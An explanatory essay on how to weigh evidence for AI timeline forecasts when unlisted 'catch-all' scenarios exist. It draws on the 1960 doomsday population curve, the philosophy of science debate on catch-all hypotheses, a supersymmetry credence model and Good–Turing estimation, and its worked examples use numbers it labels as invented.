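# How to weigh evidence for AI timeline hypotheses when rival scenarios cannot be enumerated

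## What are AI timeline hypotheses, and why can their rivals not all be listed?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, such as doing the work of a software engineer. Forecasters usually start with an account of how capability grows, work out which dates it makes probable, and compare it with a few rival accounts as new results come in. The rules of probability for making this comparison assume a complete list of the ways things could go, which nobody has. Demographers faced the same problem long before AI forecasters did, in a case that is now over.

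Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, a paper in the journal Science, fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population covering about two thousand years. They reasoned from the growth rate per person, $a$. If $a$ stays constant, population grows exponentially. If $a$ falls as the number of people $N$ rises, $a = a_0 - a_1 N$, the result is the S-shaped logistic curve, which levels off, and which fits fruit flies in milk bottles reasonably well. People, though, can communicate and cooperate, so the authors supposed that more people might mean better living conditions and faster growth. They set $a = a_0 N^{1/k}$, which gives

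$$\frac{dN}{dt} = a_0 N^{1+1/k}, \qquad N(t) = \frac{K}{(t_0 - t)^k}.$$

This curve is a hyperbola that reaches infinity at the finite date $t_0$. The best fit had $k = 0.990$, $K = 1.79 \times 10^{11}$ and $t_0 = 2026.87 \pm 5.5$ years. Because $k$ is so close to 1, each doubling takes about half the remaining time. Starting from 1960, the next doubling takes roughly 34 years, the second 17 and the third 8. The paper gave the date as Friday, 13 November 2026, von Foerster's birthday. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist interviewed in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), calls the choice of day a joke.

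The formula fit the data well, with a typical error of about 7 percent. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Elizabeth I could have used it to predict the critical date to within 110 years, and Napoleon to within 30, so the estimates had been converging. They also noted that they were extrapolating only 4 percent beyond their last observation. After publication, the curve beat conventional projections through the 1960s and 1970s, according to the economist Javier Birchenall, whose retrospective essay is the subject of Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026). In 1987 Umpleby published a check in Science titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the accuracy began to falter only around 1993.

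*In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026) puts the world's population in 2026 at about 8.3 billion. The formula gives 179 billion for one year before the critical date. Even if that date is moved later by the stated 5.5 years, with the other constants unchanged, the formula still gives more than 30 billion for today.

Cohen attributes this to people choosing to have fewer children. He says the growth rate peaked in the early 1960s, according to UA.News' *Von Foerster’s 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026). So the rate began to fall within a few years of the paper, but total population stayed near the forecast curve for another three decades. Anyone who checked the forecast against total population during that time would have kept finding it confirmed.

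Low birth rates were imaginable in 1960. The paper ends by arguing for a birth rate of about half its level at the time, and mentions heavy taxes on large families as one way to get there. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) reports that the global birth rate is now slightly under half what it was in 1960. But the authors treated the fall as something a control mechanism would have to bring about, and their formula has no term for it. The formula also fits some periods of the past better than others. In *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko refitted the series with data from 10,000 BCE to 2023, and found exponential growth at first, then something faster, and hyperbolic growth only from about 1700.

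### From population to AI

Hyperbolic growth has returned as a hypothesis about software. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, start from an equation for AI systems that do the research that improves AI systems:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,A^{1+\varepsilon},$$

where $A$ is software quality. Apart from the letters, this is the equation of 1960. The exponent $\varepsilon$ is positive when the returns to extra research effort outweigh the rate at which new ideas get harder to find, and $A$ then reaches infinity in finite time. With $\varepsilon = 0.39$ and an initial growth rate equivalent to a doubling every 4.5 months, that happens after about 17 months. Li and colleagues offer the number as an illustration and expressly not as a forecast. The economists' model from which they took the equation has the same proviso: infinity marks the place where the model breaks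 down.

A *timeline hypothesis* is a claim about how AI capability will develop. It implies probabilities for when a stated *milestone*, the event the forecaster wants to date, will arrive. The whole path of capability over time is the *trajectory*. Two quite different trajectories can reach the milestone on the same date. For example, capability could reach it in 2030 through steady progress, or through three flat years followed by a jump.

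Most published hypotheses use one of the shapes in the 1960 paper. Under exponential growth, the doubling time is fixed. Under faster-than-exponential growth, it shrinks, and the hyperbola is an extreme case. Under the third shape, growth slows and capability levels off. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that forecasters disagree strongly over whether the length of task that AI models can complete, a widely used measure, is growing faster than exponentially, and that this disagreement can lead to vastly different predictions.

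### Where the forecasts stand

Forecasts are comparable only if they date the same milestone, and they often do not. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses several milestones. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines an automated coder as AI good enough that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines a superhuman AI researcher by roughly the same test, with the company preferring to keep only its automated researchers over having the world's best human team and no AI. Top-expert-dominating AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. The blogger thezvi gives his own odds for the superhuman AI researcher in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

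*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) is a review for the research organisation RAND, drafted mostly by language models and checked by human researchers. It collects older figures from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, and from a large 2023 survey of AI researchers. The survey asked about high-level machine intelligence (machines that outperform humans at every task) and, separately, about the full automation of labour.

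| Milestone | Forecaster and date | Forecast | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | Kokotajlo, in Kokotajlo and colleagues, April 2026 | median mid-2028 | none stated |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | likely during 2027 | no substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Superhuman AI researcher | thezvi, November 2026 | somewhat under 50% in 2027 | collective action to slow AI would lengthen it |
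| Top-expert-dominating AI | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | 35–65% before 2028 | no substantial deliberate slowdown |
| General AI by Metaculus' capability tests | Sarma and colleagues, early 2026 | about five years from 2025 | depends on the question's resolution rules |
| High-level machine intelligence | survey of 2023 | median 2047 | capability alone |
| Full automation of labour | survey of 2023 | median 2116 | economic deployment as well |

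The last two rows come from the same survey but differ by 69 years. Much of the spread in the table therefore comes from differences in the questions asked. Some also comes from when they were answered, since a 2023 answer predates most of the evidence behind the 2026 ones. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that most forecasts for the past 18 months predicted slower progress than occurred.

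In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the AI Futures forecasters, gave a 50% chance that the superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. On 5 November METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, they had run their own model, and even its most aggressive settings had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. It is hard for outsiders to judge how much this evidence should change anyone's forecast, because Anthropic redacted the most important data, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports.

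A timeline hypothesis spreads probability over many years, so a headline year can mean different things. It may be the most likely year (the mode), the year by which the chance reaches 50% (the median), or the output of a model with every setting at its median. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* criticizes newspapers for comparing the modal year of an old scenario with the median of a new forecast and reporting the difference as a change of mind.

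### Bayes' theorem with two hypotheses

Bayes' theorem is the rule for shifting probability between hypotheses when evidence comes in. Suppose a forecaster considers only two hypotheses: steady growth ($S$), in which capability keeps doubling at its present pace, and an early plateau ($L$), in which it soon levels off. Before seeing new evidence, she gives $S$ a probability of 0.6 and $L$ a probability of 0.4. These are her *priors*. The numbers in this example are invented.

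The evidence, $E$, is that over the following year a chosen capability measure keeps up its old rate of growth, within a margin she fixed in advance. If $S$ is true, she would expect that with probability 0.8, because measurements are noisy. If $L$ is true the probability is 0.2, because the levelling off may not have begun yet. These are the *likelihoods*: the probability each hypothesis gives to what she in fact observed. The *posterior*, the probability of $S$ once she has taken $E$ into account, is

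$$P(S \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid S)\,P(S)}{P(E \mid S)\,P(S) + P(E \mid L)\,P(L)} = \frac{0.48}{0.48 + 0.08} \approx 0.86.$$

The ratio of the two likelihoods, $0.8 / 0.2 = 4$, is the *Bayes factor*. The odds in favour of $S$ were 3 to 2 before the evidence, and multiplying them by 4 makes them 6 to 1.

To get a timeline from this, she needs the probability of a milestone under each hypothesis. Suppose the probability of an automated coder by the end of 2030 is 0.7 under $S$ and 0.1 under $L$. Before the evidence, her overall probability for the milestone was $0.6 \times 0.7 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.46$. After the evidence it is about 0.61, provided that the year's growth affects her estimate of the date only by changing her probabilities for $S$ and $L$.

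The weak point is the denominator, which should be the total probability of $E$, counting every way $E$ could come about. The two terms add up to that total only if either $S$ or $L$ must be true. A demographer in 1960 who considered only two hypotheses, exponential growth at a constant rate and the hyperbola, would have found that the population estimates pushed the hyperbola's posterior close to 1, because doubling times had shrunk over the centuries. Her arithmetic would have been correct, but the theorem only redistributes probability among the hypotheses included in the calculation, and she had not included the true one.

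### Why the list stays incomplete

The obvious remedy is a longer list. It helps, but there are three separate reasons why it never finishes the job.

Some trajectories have not occurred to anyone. This is *unawareness*, which differs from being unsure which of several known possibilities is true. Birchenall gives the example of an observer in 200 BCE who, extrapolating from Neolithic population growth, would have expected the population to reach today's level by about the year 1000. He similarly argues that von Foerster mistook the demographic conditions of his own time for permanent ones. A forecaster can suspect that she is making the same mistake, but she cannot write down the alternative she is missing, because she would have to be aware of it to do so.

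Other trajectories are made of familiar parts, but there are too many combinations to list. AI progress depends on at least computing power, algorithms, money and politics. If each of these four can move faster, slower or at the same pace as before in any given year, there are 81 combinations for one year and about 3.5 billion for five. Small additions can also change the shape of the whole curve. In the equation that Li and colleagues study, a fixed delay between making an improvement and using it is enough to prevent the explosion altogether.

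Simulation partly solves this problem. A model such as that of the AI Futures Project draws its settings at random many times, so it covers a great many combinations without anyone having to name them, but only combinations of factors for which it has settings. Such models tend to leave out politics, and the condition "no substantial deliberate slowdown" in the table excludes a whole family of trajectories without giving it a probability.

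Some rivals are stated too vaguely to be weighed against evidence. "A new paradigm is needed before AI can match people" may well be true, but it doesn't specify how probable another year of growth at the old rate is. Someone who holds the view could accept that year as the old paradigm's last success, or could take a slowdown as vindication. Until somebody adds a measure, a rate or a date, the claim has no likelihood, so Bayes' theorem can't be applied to it. Naam comes much closer to a usable hypothesis in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He uses the length of real internal tasks that AI completes at OpenAI with 80% success, and he finds that it grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than well-known forecasts implied. With a growth rate for the coming years, this would be a timeline hypothesis.

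A vague hypothesis can still be true, however. Von Foerster and colleagues mocked optimists for hoping that "at some time, somehow, something will happen" to stop the acceleration of population growth. That hope was too vague for any census to count for or against it, but it turned out to be correct.

The *catch-all* is the hypothesis that none of the named hypotheses is true. In the example, it is the claim "neither $S$ nor $L$", which includes every alternative described in the preceding paragraphs. Its content depends on which hypotheses have been named, so it covers less once somebody adds a faster-than-exponential hypothesis to the list. Since $S$, $L$ or the catch-all $C$ must be true, adding the term $P(E \mid C)\,P(C)$ formally completes the denominator. But neither factor has an obvious value. Renewed growth at the old rate is likely under some of the trajectories in $C$ and unlikely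 under others, and nobody has the full set to average over.

Forecasters make room for the catch-all anyway, though they usually don't call it that. In April 2025 two versions of the AI Futures Project's model gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder, the coding milestone the group used at the time. Eli Lifland put his own median at 2030, partly in case the model was flawed or had left something out. By January 2026 he was adjusting a newer model's dates, moving the automated coder about a year and a half later and top-expert-dominating AI about a year and a half earlier. He moved the second date earlier because the model left out the automation of hardware research and of the wider economy. A general worry that a model may be flawed doesn't indicate whether to move a date earlier or later. Lifland's later date in 2025 came at least partly from other models and rules of thumb,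 which are hypotheses he could name.

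## What does evidence show when one of the rivals is "something else"?

With two named hypotheses, $H_1$ and $H_2$, and the catch-all $C$, Bayes' theorem becomes

$$P(H_1 \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H_1)\,P(H_1)}{P(E \mid H_1)\,P(H_1) + P(E \mid H_2)\,P(H_2) + P(E \mid C)\,P(C)}.$$

The likelihoods under $H_1$ and $H_2$ follow from what those hypotheses claim, and a forecaster can at least argue about how large $P(C)$ should be. But $P(E \mid C)$ is undefined, because nobody has the full set of trajectories in $C$ to average over.

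Suppose $H_1$ is fast growth, in which capability goes on doubling at least as quickly as it does now, and $H_2$ is a plateau, in which growth soon fades. The forecaster gives each a prior of 0.4 and leaves 0.2 for $C$. Her evidence is that a chosen capability measure at least doubles in the next six months, which has a probability of 0.6 under fast growth and 0.15 under the plateau. All these numbers are invented. With $x$ for the unknown $P(E \mid C)$,

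$$P(H_1 \mid E) = \frac{0.24}{0.24 + 0.06 + 0.2x}.$$

| $P(E \mid C)$ | Fast growth | Plateau | Catch-all | Fast growth : plateau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | 4:1 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 4:1 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 4:1 |

The odds of fast growth against the plateau rise from 1:1 to 4:1 in every row, because both posteriors have the same denominator and it cancels. But the probability of fast growth is 0.80 if no unnamed trajectory could have produced the evidence, and 0.48 if every unnamed trajectory would certainly have produced it.

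Evidence supports a hypothesis only if it is likelier when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. "False" covers the catch-all as well as the named rival, so for fast growth the relevant comparison is with

$$P(E \mid \text{not-}H_1) = \frac{0.4 \times 0.15 + 0.2x}{0.6} = 0.1 + \frac{x}{3}.$$

This can't exceed 0.43, which is less than 0.6. The forecaster therefore knows that the evidence supports fast growth, whatever $C$ contains, but she doesn't know how strongly. The Bayes factor for fast growth is 4 against the plateau, but it could be anywhere between 1.4 and 6 against everything else.

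Evidence that favors fast growth over the plateau can still lower the probability of fast growth. Suppose the measure grows at least eightfold in the six months, an outcome with a probability of 0.2 under fast growth, 0.05 under the plateau and 0.8 under the catch-all, $C$. This evidence again favors fast growth over the plateau by 4:1. But the probability of fast growth falls from 0.40 to about 0.31, because the evidence has a probability of 0.3 if fast growth is false and only 0.2 if it is true. The probability of $C$ rises from 0.20 to about 0.62. With these likelihoods for the named hypotheses, the evidence lowers the probability of fast growth whenever $P(E \mid C)$ exceeds 0.5.

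The philosopher Wesley Salmon describes a case like this from nineteenth-century optics in *Rationality and Objectivity in Science* (1990). Physicists were choosing between wave and particle theories of light, and the wave theory was well ahead. In 1831 David Brewster, who still favoured particles, objected that the wave theory could not explain why certain gases absorb one precise wavelength of sunlight and let its close neighbours through, leaving dark lines in the spectrum. The particle theory could not explain the lines either, and Salmon remarks that, with hindsight, the catch-all hypothesis was looking very strong. The explanation turned out to involve the stability of atoms, which classical physics could not account for.

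### Keeping "something else" in the calculation

The statistician Leonard Savage thought a forecaster in this position should add "something else" to the bottom of her list. George Barnard, another statistician, disagreed in a discussion published in 1962, which the philosopher Deborah Mayo later posted on her blog as Barnard's *The “catch-all” factor* (2015). Savage admitted that the probability of a given result under "something else" is likely to be especially vague, and called this "an unpleasant reality". He expected it to do little harm because the prior of "something else" is usually very small. In the example, he would be right if $P(C)$ were 0.02 and the two named hypotheses shared the rest equally, because the probability of fast growth would then stay between 0.76 and 0.80, but the vagueness matters a great deal when $P(C)$ is 0.2.

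Barnard asked Savage for the probability that a penny comes up heads, given "something else". Nobody knows that probability, and a hypothesis is useful in Bayes' theorem only if people can use it to compute probabilities for the data. Barnard argued that this requires very well defined hypotheses.

Abner Shimony, a philosopher and physicist, gave the catch-all a larger role in his 1970 essay "Scientific Inference". His position, which he called tempered personalism, treats probabilities as a person's degrees of belief but puts a constraint on them. In *Vindication*, a reply to the philosopher Paul Teller, he restates the constraint that a seriously proposed hypothesis should get a prior high enough to give it a chance of acceptance by the end of the inquiry. Salmon reports that Shimony also thought scientists, having learned from experience how hard their work is, should give fairly low priors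 to the hypotheses they have and a fairly high one to the catch-all.

Teller objected that "seriously proposed" is vague, and that we can learn only from experience whether serious proposals are nearer the truth than others. Shimony largely accepted the second point. He answered the first by suggesting that a serious proposal is one made in circumstances that have produced good guesses before, and he preferred to read this broadly. He also warned against using unspecified doubts as a universal objection, because no inquiry can make progress if the mere possibility of some unknown bias is enough to undermine every check on a hypothesis. The same warning applies to dismissing every AI forecast on the ground that the truth might be something else.

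A forecaster who follows Shimony still has no value for $P(E \mid C)$. The tempering condition is a rule about priors, and Shimony says it constrains judgements of likelihood only somewhat, so two people can still differ greatly. In 2016, the philosophers Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn tried to avoid this problem by leaving the catch-all's prior and likelihood in the formula as the symbols $\tau$ and $x$. Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*, found it quite unclear how to understand these symbols. If $\tau$ has a definite but unknown value, it limits how much probability anyone can later transfer to a newly described hypothesis; otherwise, there may be no such limit. In either case, the forecaster has no numerical posterior to publish, because the formula still contains $\tau$ and $x$.

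### Comparing only the named hypotheses

Salmon thought that assigning a likelihood to the catch-all would mean guessing the future history of science. He proposed to leave it out and divide one posterior by the other:

$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid E)}{P(H_2 \mid E)} = \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H_1)}{P(E \mid H_2)}.$$

$C$ does not appear. A scientist who prefers $H_1$ should switch to $H_2$ when the Bayes factor for $H_2$ exceeds the prior odds against it. Salmon defended this rule as a description of how science works, since scientists rarely give up an old theory until they have a replacement.

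He also applied the ratio when even a named hypothesis lacks a clear likelihood. Its supporters can add an assumption that supplies one, provided they include the assumption's plausibility in the prior. Suppose a believer in the plateau says that growth will fade, but only after the current generation of data centres is running. This raises the likelihood of the evidence from 0.15 to 0.6, the same as under fast growth. But if the delay has a probability of 0.25 given a plateau, the prior of "plateau with delay" is only 0.1. Fast growth is still four times as probable, by 0.24 to 0.06, just as it was without the extra assumption.

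Likelihoodists, most notably the statistician Richard Royall and the philosopher Elliott Sober, leave out the priors as well. They hold that evidence favours $H_1$ over $H_2$ if it is more likely under $H_1$, and that the ratio of the likelihoods measures how strongly. In the running example this gives the same 4:1, because the priors are equal. If the priors were 0.1 for fast growth and 0.7 for the plateau, a likelihoodist would still favour fast growth by 4:1, while Salmon's ratio would favour the plateau by 7:4.

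A card draw illustrates a standard difficulty for likelihoodism. If someone draws the ace of spades from a shuffled pack, the probability of that result is 1/52 for an ordinary pack and 1 for a pack made up entirely of aces of spades, so the evidence favours the trick pack by 52 to 1. Similarly, a growth curve drawn through every past data point will have a higher likelihood than any simpler curve. A likelihoodist can accept both results, since saying that evidence favours a hypothesis is not the same as believing it, but deciding what to believe then requires something besides likelihoods.

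In her comments on the 1962 discussion, Mayo adds that such comparisons can favour one hypothesis over another even when there is evidence for neither, as the eightfold jump did. She also says that a ratio has no fixed meaning across cases, so it's unclear whether 10, 50 or 800 should count as high.

Salmon acknowledged that his method evaluates no theory individually. This is a serious limitation for anyone who has to act on a forecast. For example, a planner in a labour ministry might have a retraining programme so expensive that she should start it only if the probability of fast growth is above 0.7. The 4:1 ratio is compatible with both 0.80 and 0.48, so she can't use it alone to decide. If her decision depends on when an automated coder arrives, she also needs the probability of that milestone under $C$, which nobody has.

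If the planner assumes that one of the named hypotheses is true, the probability of fast growth is $0.24/(0.24+0.06) = 0.80$. Dennis Lindley, a leading Bayesian, took roughly this approach in the exchange with Barnard. He argued that a posterior only gives the probabilities among the hypotheses people have suggested so far, and that if somebody thinks of a brilliant new one, they can add it. The same 0.80 appears in the top row of the table, where $P(E \mid C)$ is 0. So if she treats the conditional figure as an unconditional one, she is in effect assuming that no unnamed trajectory could have produced the evidence, which is the assumption most favourable to fast growth.

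Barnard pointed out a second problem. Two conditional probabilities are comparable only if they rest on the same assumptions. A forecaster who considers two growth curves and another who considers five may both report 0.8 for fast growth, but the two figures might not mean the same thing. Lindley replied that all probabilities are conditional, and that if his probability was one third, he would bet at 2 to 1. Barnard answered that Lindley would do so only if he knew the condition was true. The statistician I. J. Good suggested a conditional bet, which is called off if the condition turns out to be false.

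Good's suggestion shows when the ratio is enough. Suppose the retraining programme is better than waiting by an amount $g_1$ under fast growth, worse by $g_2$ under the plateau, and better by $g_C$ under the catch-all, where $g_C$ may be negative. Its expected advantage is

$$P(H_1 \mid E)\,g_1 - P(H_2 \mid E)\,g_2 + P(C \mid E)\,g_C.$$

In a conditional bet, $g_C$ is zero because the stakes are returned. The planner should then start the programme if $4g_1$ is greater than $g_2$, and the 4:1 ratio is the only evidence she needs. Some choices are close to this, such as which of two growth models to spend the next month improving. A retraining programme isn't, because the ministry can't get its money back if AI follows a path that nobody listed.

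### Testing one claim at a time

Mayo concludes that scientists should stop trying to give hypotheses probabilities and should test them severely instead. In her replies to readers of the exchange, she argues that the catch-all is a special problem for people who assign these probabilities, and that a statistician who tests hypotheses "can start anywhere". A claim passes a severe test if the data agree with it and the test would very probably have produced worse agreement had the claim been false. Mayo (2018), in *Taboos of Induction and Falsification*, traces the idea to Karl Popper, who thought scientists look for bold hypotheses rather than highly probable ones, and then try hard to refute them.

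For a broad claim such as "growth will stay fast until 2035", the condition "had the claim been false" still includes the catch-all, because the claim could fail in ways nobody has imagined. A narrow claim can avoid this problem. For example, if the claim that the measure doubled at least once in the past six months is false, the measure grew more slowly. The forecaster can then work out from the known measurement error how often slower growth would have looked like a doubling, without considering trajectories nobody has thought of.

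Tests can also show that both named hypotheses fit the evidence poorly, which a ratio can't. The evidence in the second example was growth of *at least* eightfold, so its probability under each hypothesis is the chance of a result at least that extreme. At the conventional 5 percent threshold, the forecaster would reject the plateau, under which that probability is 0.05, and keep fast growth, under which it is 0.2. But she could not conclude that fast growth is true. Mayo insists that rejecting one model doesn't justify inferring another unless further tests have ruled out the ways the new one could be wrong.

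Mayo (1996), in *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge*, also expects an account of inference to help show where the error lies when a prediction fails. That would be useful in AI forecasting, because when a model of AI progress makes a wrong prediction, the growth curve may be wrong, the benchmark may have been too easy, or the evaluators may have failed to get the best out of the AI they tested. People can check each of these possibilities separately.

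One reader of Mayo's blog, omaclaren, objected that testers also exclude possibilities, since they rely on a model whose assumptions they have checked only under the conditions they thought to vary. He accepted such assumptions if they are provisional and a counterexample could refute them. "Something else" doesn't meet that standard, because no observation could be a counterexample to it.

The planner may learn that growth really was fast last year and that the benchmark was sound. These results are useful and may rule out some forecasts, but they don't give her a probability that growth will stay fast, and Mayo doesn't claim that they do. To compare the cost of a programme with the chance that it will be needed, she still has to estimate that chance some other way.

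### Unknown explanations, one piece of evidence at a time

The philosopher Richard Dawid and the physicist James Wells put numbers on unspecified alternatives in *A Bayesian Model of Credence in Low Energy Supersymmetry* (2024). They wanted to know how much physicists should have believed in supersymmetry before and after the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) failed to find it. Supersymmetry is the hypothesis that every known type of particle has a partner with a different spin. In the low-energy version, the partners are light enough to be within, or not far beyond, the reach of colliders.

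They began with two yes-or-no questions: whether low-energy supersymmetry holds, and whether the electromagnetic, weak and strong forces are remnants of a single force, as grand unified theories claim. The four combinations of answers cover every possibility. Answering no to both gives the established standard model of particle physics.

They then added unknown explanations to each of the four. For each fact that supersymmetry or grand unification might explain, they introduced a hypothesis $U$: some other theory explains this fact. One such fact is that the strengths of the three forces appear to converge at very high energies. By definition, a theory that explains the fact makes it certain, so its likelihood under $U$ is 1. If $u$ is the probability of $U$, the likelihood of a fact $E$ under one of the four basic hypotheses $H$ becomes

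$$P(E \mid H) = (1 - u)\,P(E \mid H, \text{not-}U) + u.$$

Dawid and Wells put the chance of the convergence under the standard model alone at 0.001. With $u = 0.025$, that chance rises to about 0.026, nearly all of it from the unknown explanation. The remaining uncertainty is in $u$, and people can at least discuss how often someone has found an unexpected explanation for this kind of fact.

This limits how much a single fact can support a theory. If $u$ is 0.025, a theory that predicts the fact with certainty can have a Bayes factor of at most 40 over the standard model, however improbable the fact would otherwise be. Dawid and Wells draw this conclusion about an argument from the enormous gap between two basic energy scales, which many physicists had found very powerful. They think it hardly matters whether the coincidence is one in $10^4$ or one in $10^{16}$, because it is seldom wise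 to put the chance of an unknown explanation below 1 percent.

They ran the model for several imaginary physicists. Three of them differed as follows:

| | Optimist | Neutral | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior of low-energy supersymmetry | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Prior of grand unification | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Prior of an unknown explanation, for each of three facts | 0.0125 | 0.025 | 0.05 |
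| Supersymmetry before the LHC | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| Supersymmetry after the LHC | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.19 |

The optimist and the neutral physicist have the same priors for supersymmetry and for grand unification, so their figures of 0.82 and 0.69 differ only because of their views about alternative explanations. The pessimist also starts from lower priors, so the gap between her and the others has more than one cause.

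The probabilities fell so little after the empty search partly because Dawid and Wells gave that result a likelihood of 0.5 under supersymmetry. They thought that versions with mostly heavy partners were as probable beforehand as the others. A physicist who had expected light partners would use a lower number and lose more confidence. The LHC also found the Higgs boson at a low mass, which supersymmetry predicts and the standard model merely allows. These likelihoods are judgements, and the posteriors are only as good as those judgements. Dawid and Wells say that their aim is to show how assumptions and data combine, not to advertise particular values.

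Forecasters could use the same construction. In the running example, let $U$ be the hypothesis that some unlisted cause makes the measure double, and give it a probability of 0.1. The likelihood of the evidence rises from 0.6 to 0.64 under fast growth and from 0.15 to 0.235 under the plateau, so the Bayes factor between them drops from 4 to about 2.7. An unnamed rival leaves the 4:1 ratio unchanged, but an unnamed cause that could operate under either of the named hypotheses can change it.

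For the method to work as well for AI as it does in physics, forecasters would need a baseline like the standard model, a well-tested theory that assigns probabilities to the data when the interesting hypotheses are false. "No fast growth" is not such a theory. They would also need a record from which to estimate $u$. Dawid and Wells relied on the success rate of theories in a mature science and settled on about 1 in 40 for a new theory with no special support, but AI forecasting has a much shorter record.

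The unknown explanations would also have to be independent of one another. In the supersymmetry model, the probability that unknown theories explain two facts is $0.025 \times 0.025$, or about 1 in 1,600. Measures of AI progress are more closely related. One undiscovered training method could speed up several of them, and one flaw in how companies test their models could inflate them all. If a single unknown cause with a probability of 0.025 accounted for two measures, multiplying would understate its probability by a factor of 40.

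The hardest condition to meet is that a timeline forecaster has to say when the milestone will arrive if the unknown cause is the real one. Dawid and Wells asked whether supersymmetry is viable, and for that question an unknown theory only had to be able to explain known facts. The hypothesis "something else made the measure double" gives last year's result a likelihood of 1, but it implies nothing about whether the measure will double again.

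## How much probability should be kept for trajectories nobody has described?

The forecaster in the running example gave fast growth and the plateau 0.4 each and kept 0.2, an invented number, for the catch-all $C$. She had to give $C$ some probability, because a hypothesis with a prior of zero has a posterior of zero whatever the evidence. Otherwise she could never have learned that the truth was missing from her list.

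The catch-all's prior limits how precise her forecast can be. Suppose she wants the probability of general AI by 2036, and that it is 0.7 under fast growth and 0.1 under the plateau. Let $c$ be the prior of the catch-all, with the rest split equally between the two named hypotheses, and let $y$ be the unknown probability of the milestone if the catch-all is true. Then

$$P(\text{milestone}) = 0.4\,(1-c) + c\,y.$$

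With $c = 0.2$, the answer lies between 0.32 and 0.52, depending on $y$. The range always has width $c$, so she can narrow it only with an argument for a smaller catch-all or information about $y$.

### Counting past failures

In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher Kyle Stanford argues that scientists' lists of possible theories are usually incomplete, because scientists have repeatedly failed to think of alternatives that fitted the evidence they already had and that later scientists accepted. Darwin, for example, supposed that the parts of the body release particles, which collect in the reproductive cells and carry traits to the offspring. According to Stanford, Darwin never considered that parent and child might resemble each other because both develop from the same inherited material. An older argument, the pessimistic induction, relies on the record of past theories rather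 than of the scientists who made them: many successful theories turned out to be false, so today's probably will too. Magnus (2009), in *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation*, defends Stanford's argument against the charge that it is a red herring, and thinks it leads to a richer criticism of scientific realism than the older one does.

Stanford's argument is a good reason to reserve some probability, but it can't be used to work out how much. It also concerns theories about what the world is made of, which fail if they get that wrong, whereas a timeline hypothesis can be wrong about how AI develops and still give the right date.

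In *Memo on the grain of truth problem*, Sempere (2024) applies the same kind of argument to AI. He lists six accounts of the future and what he thinks each one missed. In 2005 Ray Kurzweil expected a distinct singularity, but progress has so far been continuous. Robin Hanson's *Age of Em* (2016) assumed that the first human-level AI would be digital copies of particular people. In 2019 Eric Drexler expected many specialist systems that would trade with each other, but language models turned out to be generalists. Sempere leaves open what the most recent account, published by Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024, will turn out to have missed.

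That makes five misses out of five. Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, would give the next account a $6/7$ chance of missing something too. This is far too high for the catch-all's prior, because it's much easier to miss something important than to be wrong about the whole trajectory. The count also depends on when someone judges the accounts. Sempere faulted Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) because AI had so far been more of a tool than an agent. He might judge the book differently now that AI agents work for hours without help.

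I. J. Good, the statistician who suggested the conditional bet, published a more careful way of counting in 1953 and credited the main idea to Alan Turing. Suppose a biologist has caught $N$ butterflies and wants to know the probability that the next one will belong to a species she hasn't caught yet. The Good–Turing estimate is $n_1/N$, where $n_1$ is the number of species she has caught exactly once.

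To see why, let $p_i$ be the probability that any one catch belongs to species $i$. For a catch to be the first of its species after $N-1$ others, that species must have escaped $N-1$ times and then turned up. Adding over all species, the probability of a new one is

$$\sum_i p_i (1-p_i)^{N-1}.$$

The expected number of species that turn up exactly once in $N$ catches is

$$E[n_1] = \sum_i N p_i (1-p_i)^{N-1},$$

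which is $N$ times the same sum. So $n_1/N$ estimates the probability of a new species after $N-1$ catches, and if $N$ is large, one more catch hardly changes it. The biologist doesn't need to know how many species exist.

A forecaster could use past technologies in place of the butterflies. Suppose she looks up 20 technology trends and sorts them by what happened next. Seven faded, five continued at the old rate, four sped up, and regulation stopped two. A war ended one, and a substitute product ended another. Two kinds of outcome occurred only once, so she would set $c$ at $2/20 = 0.10$.

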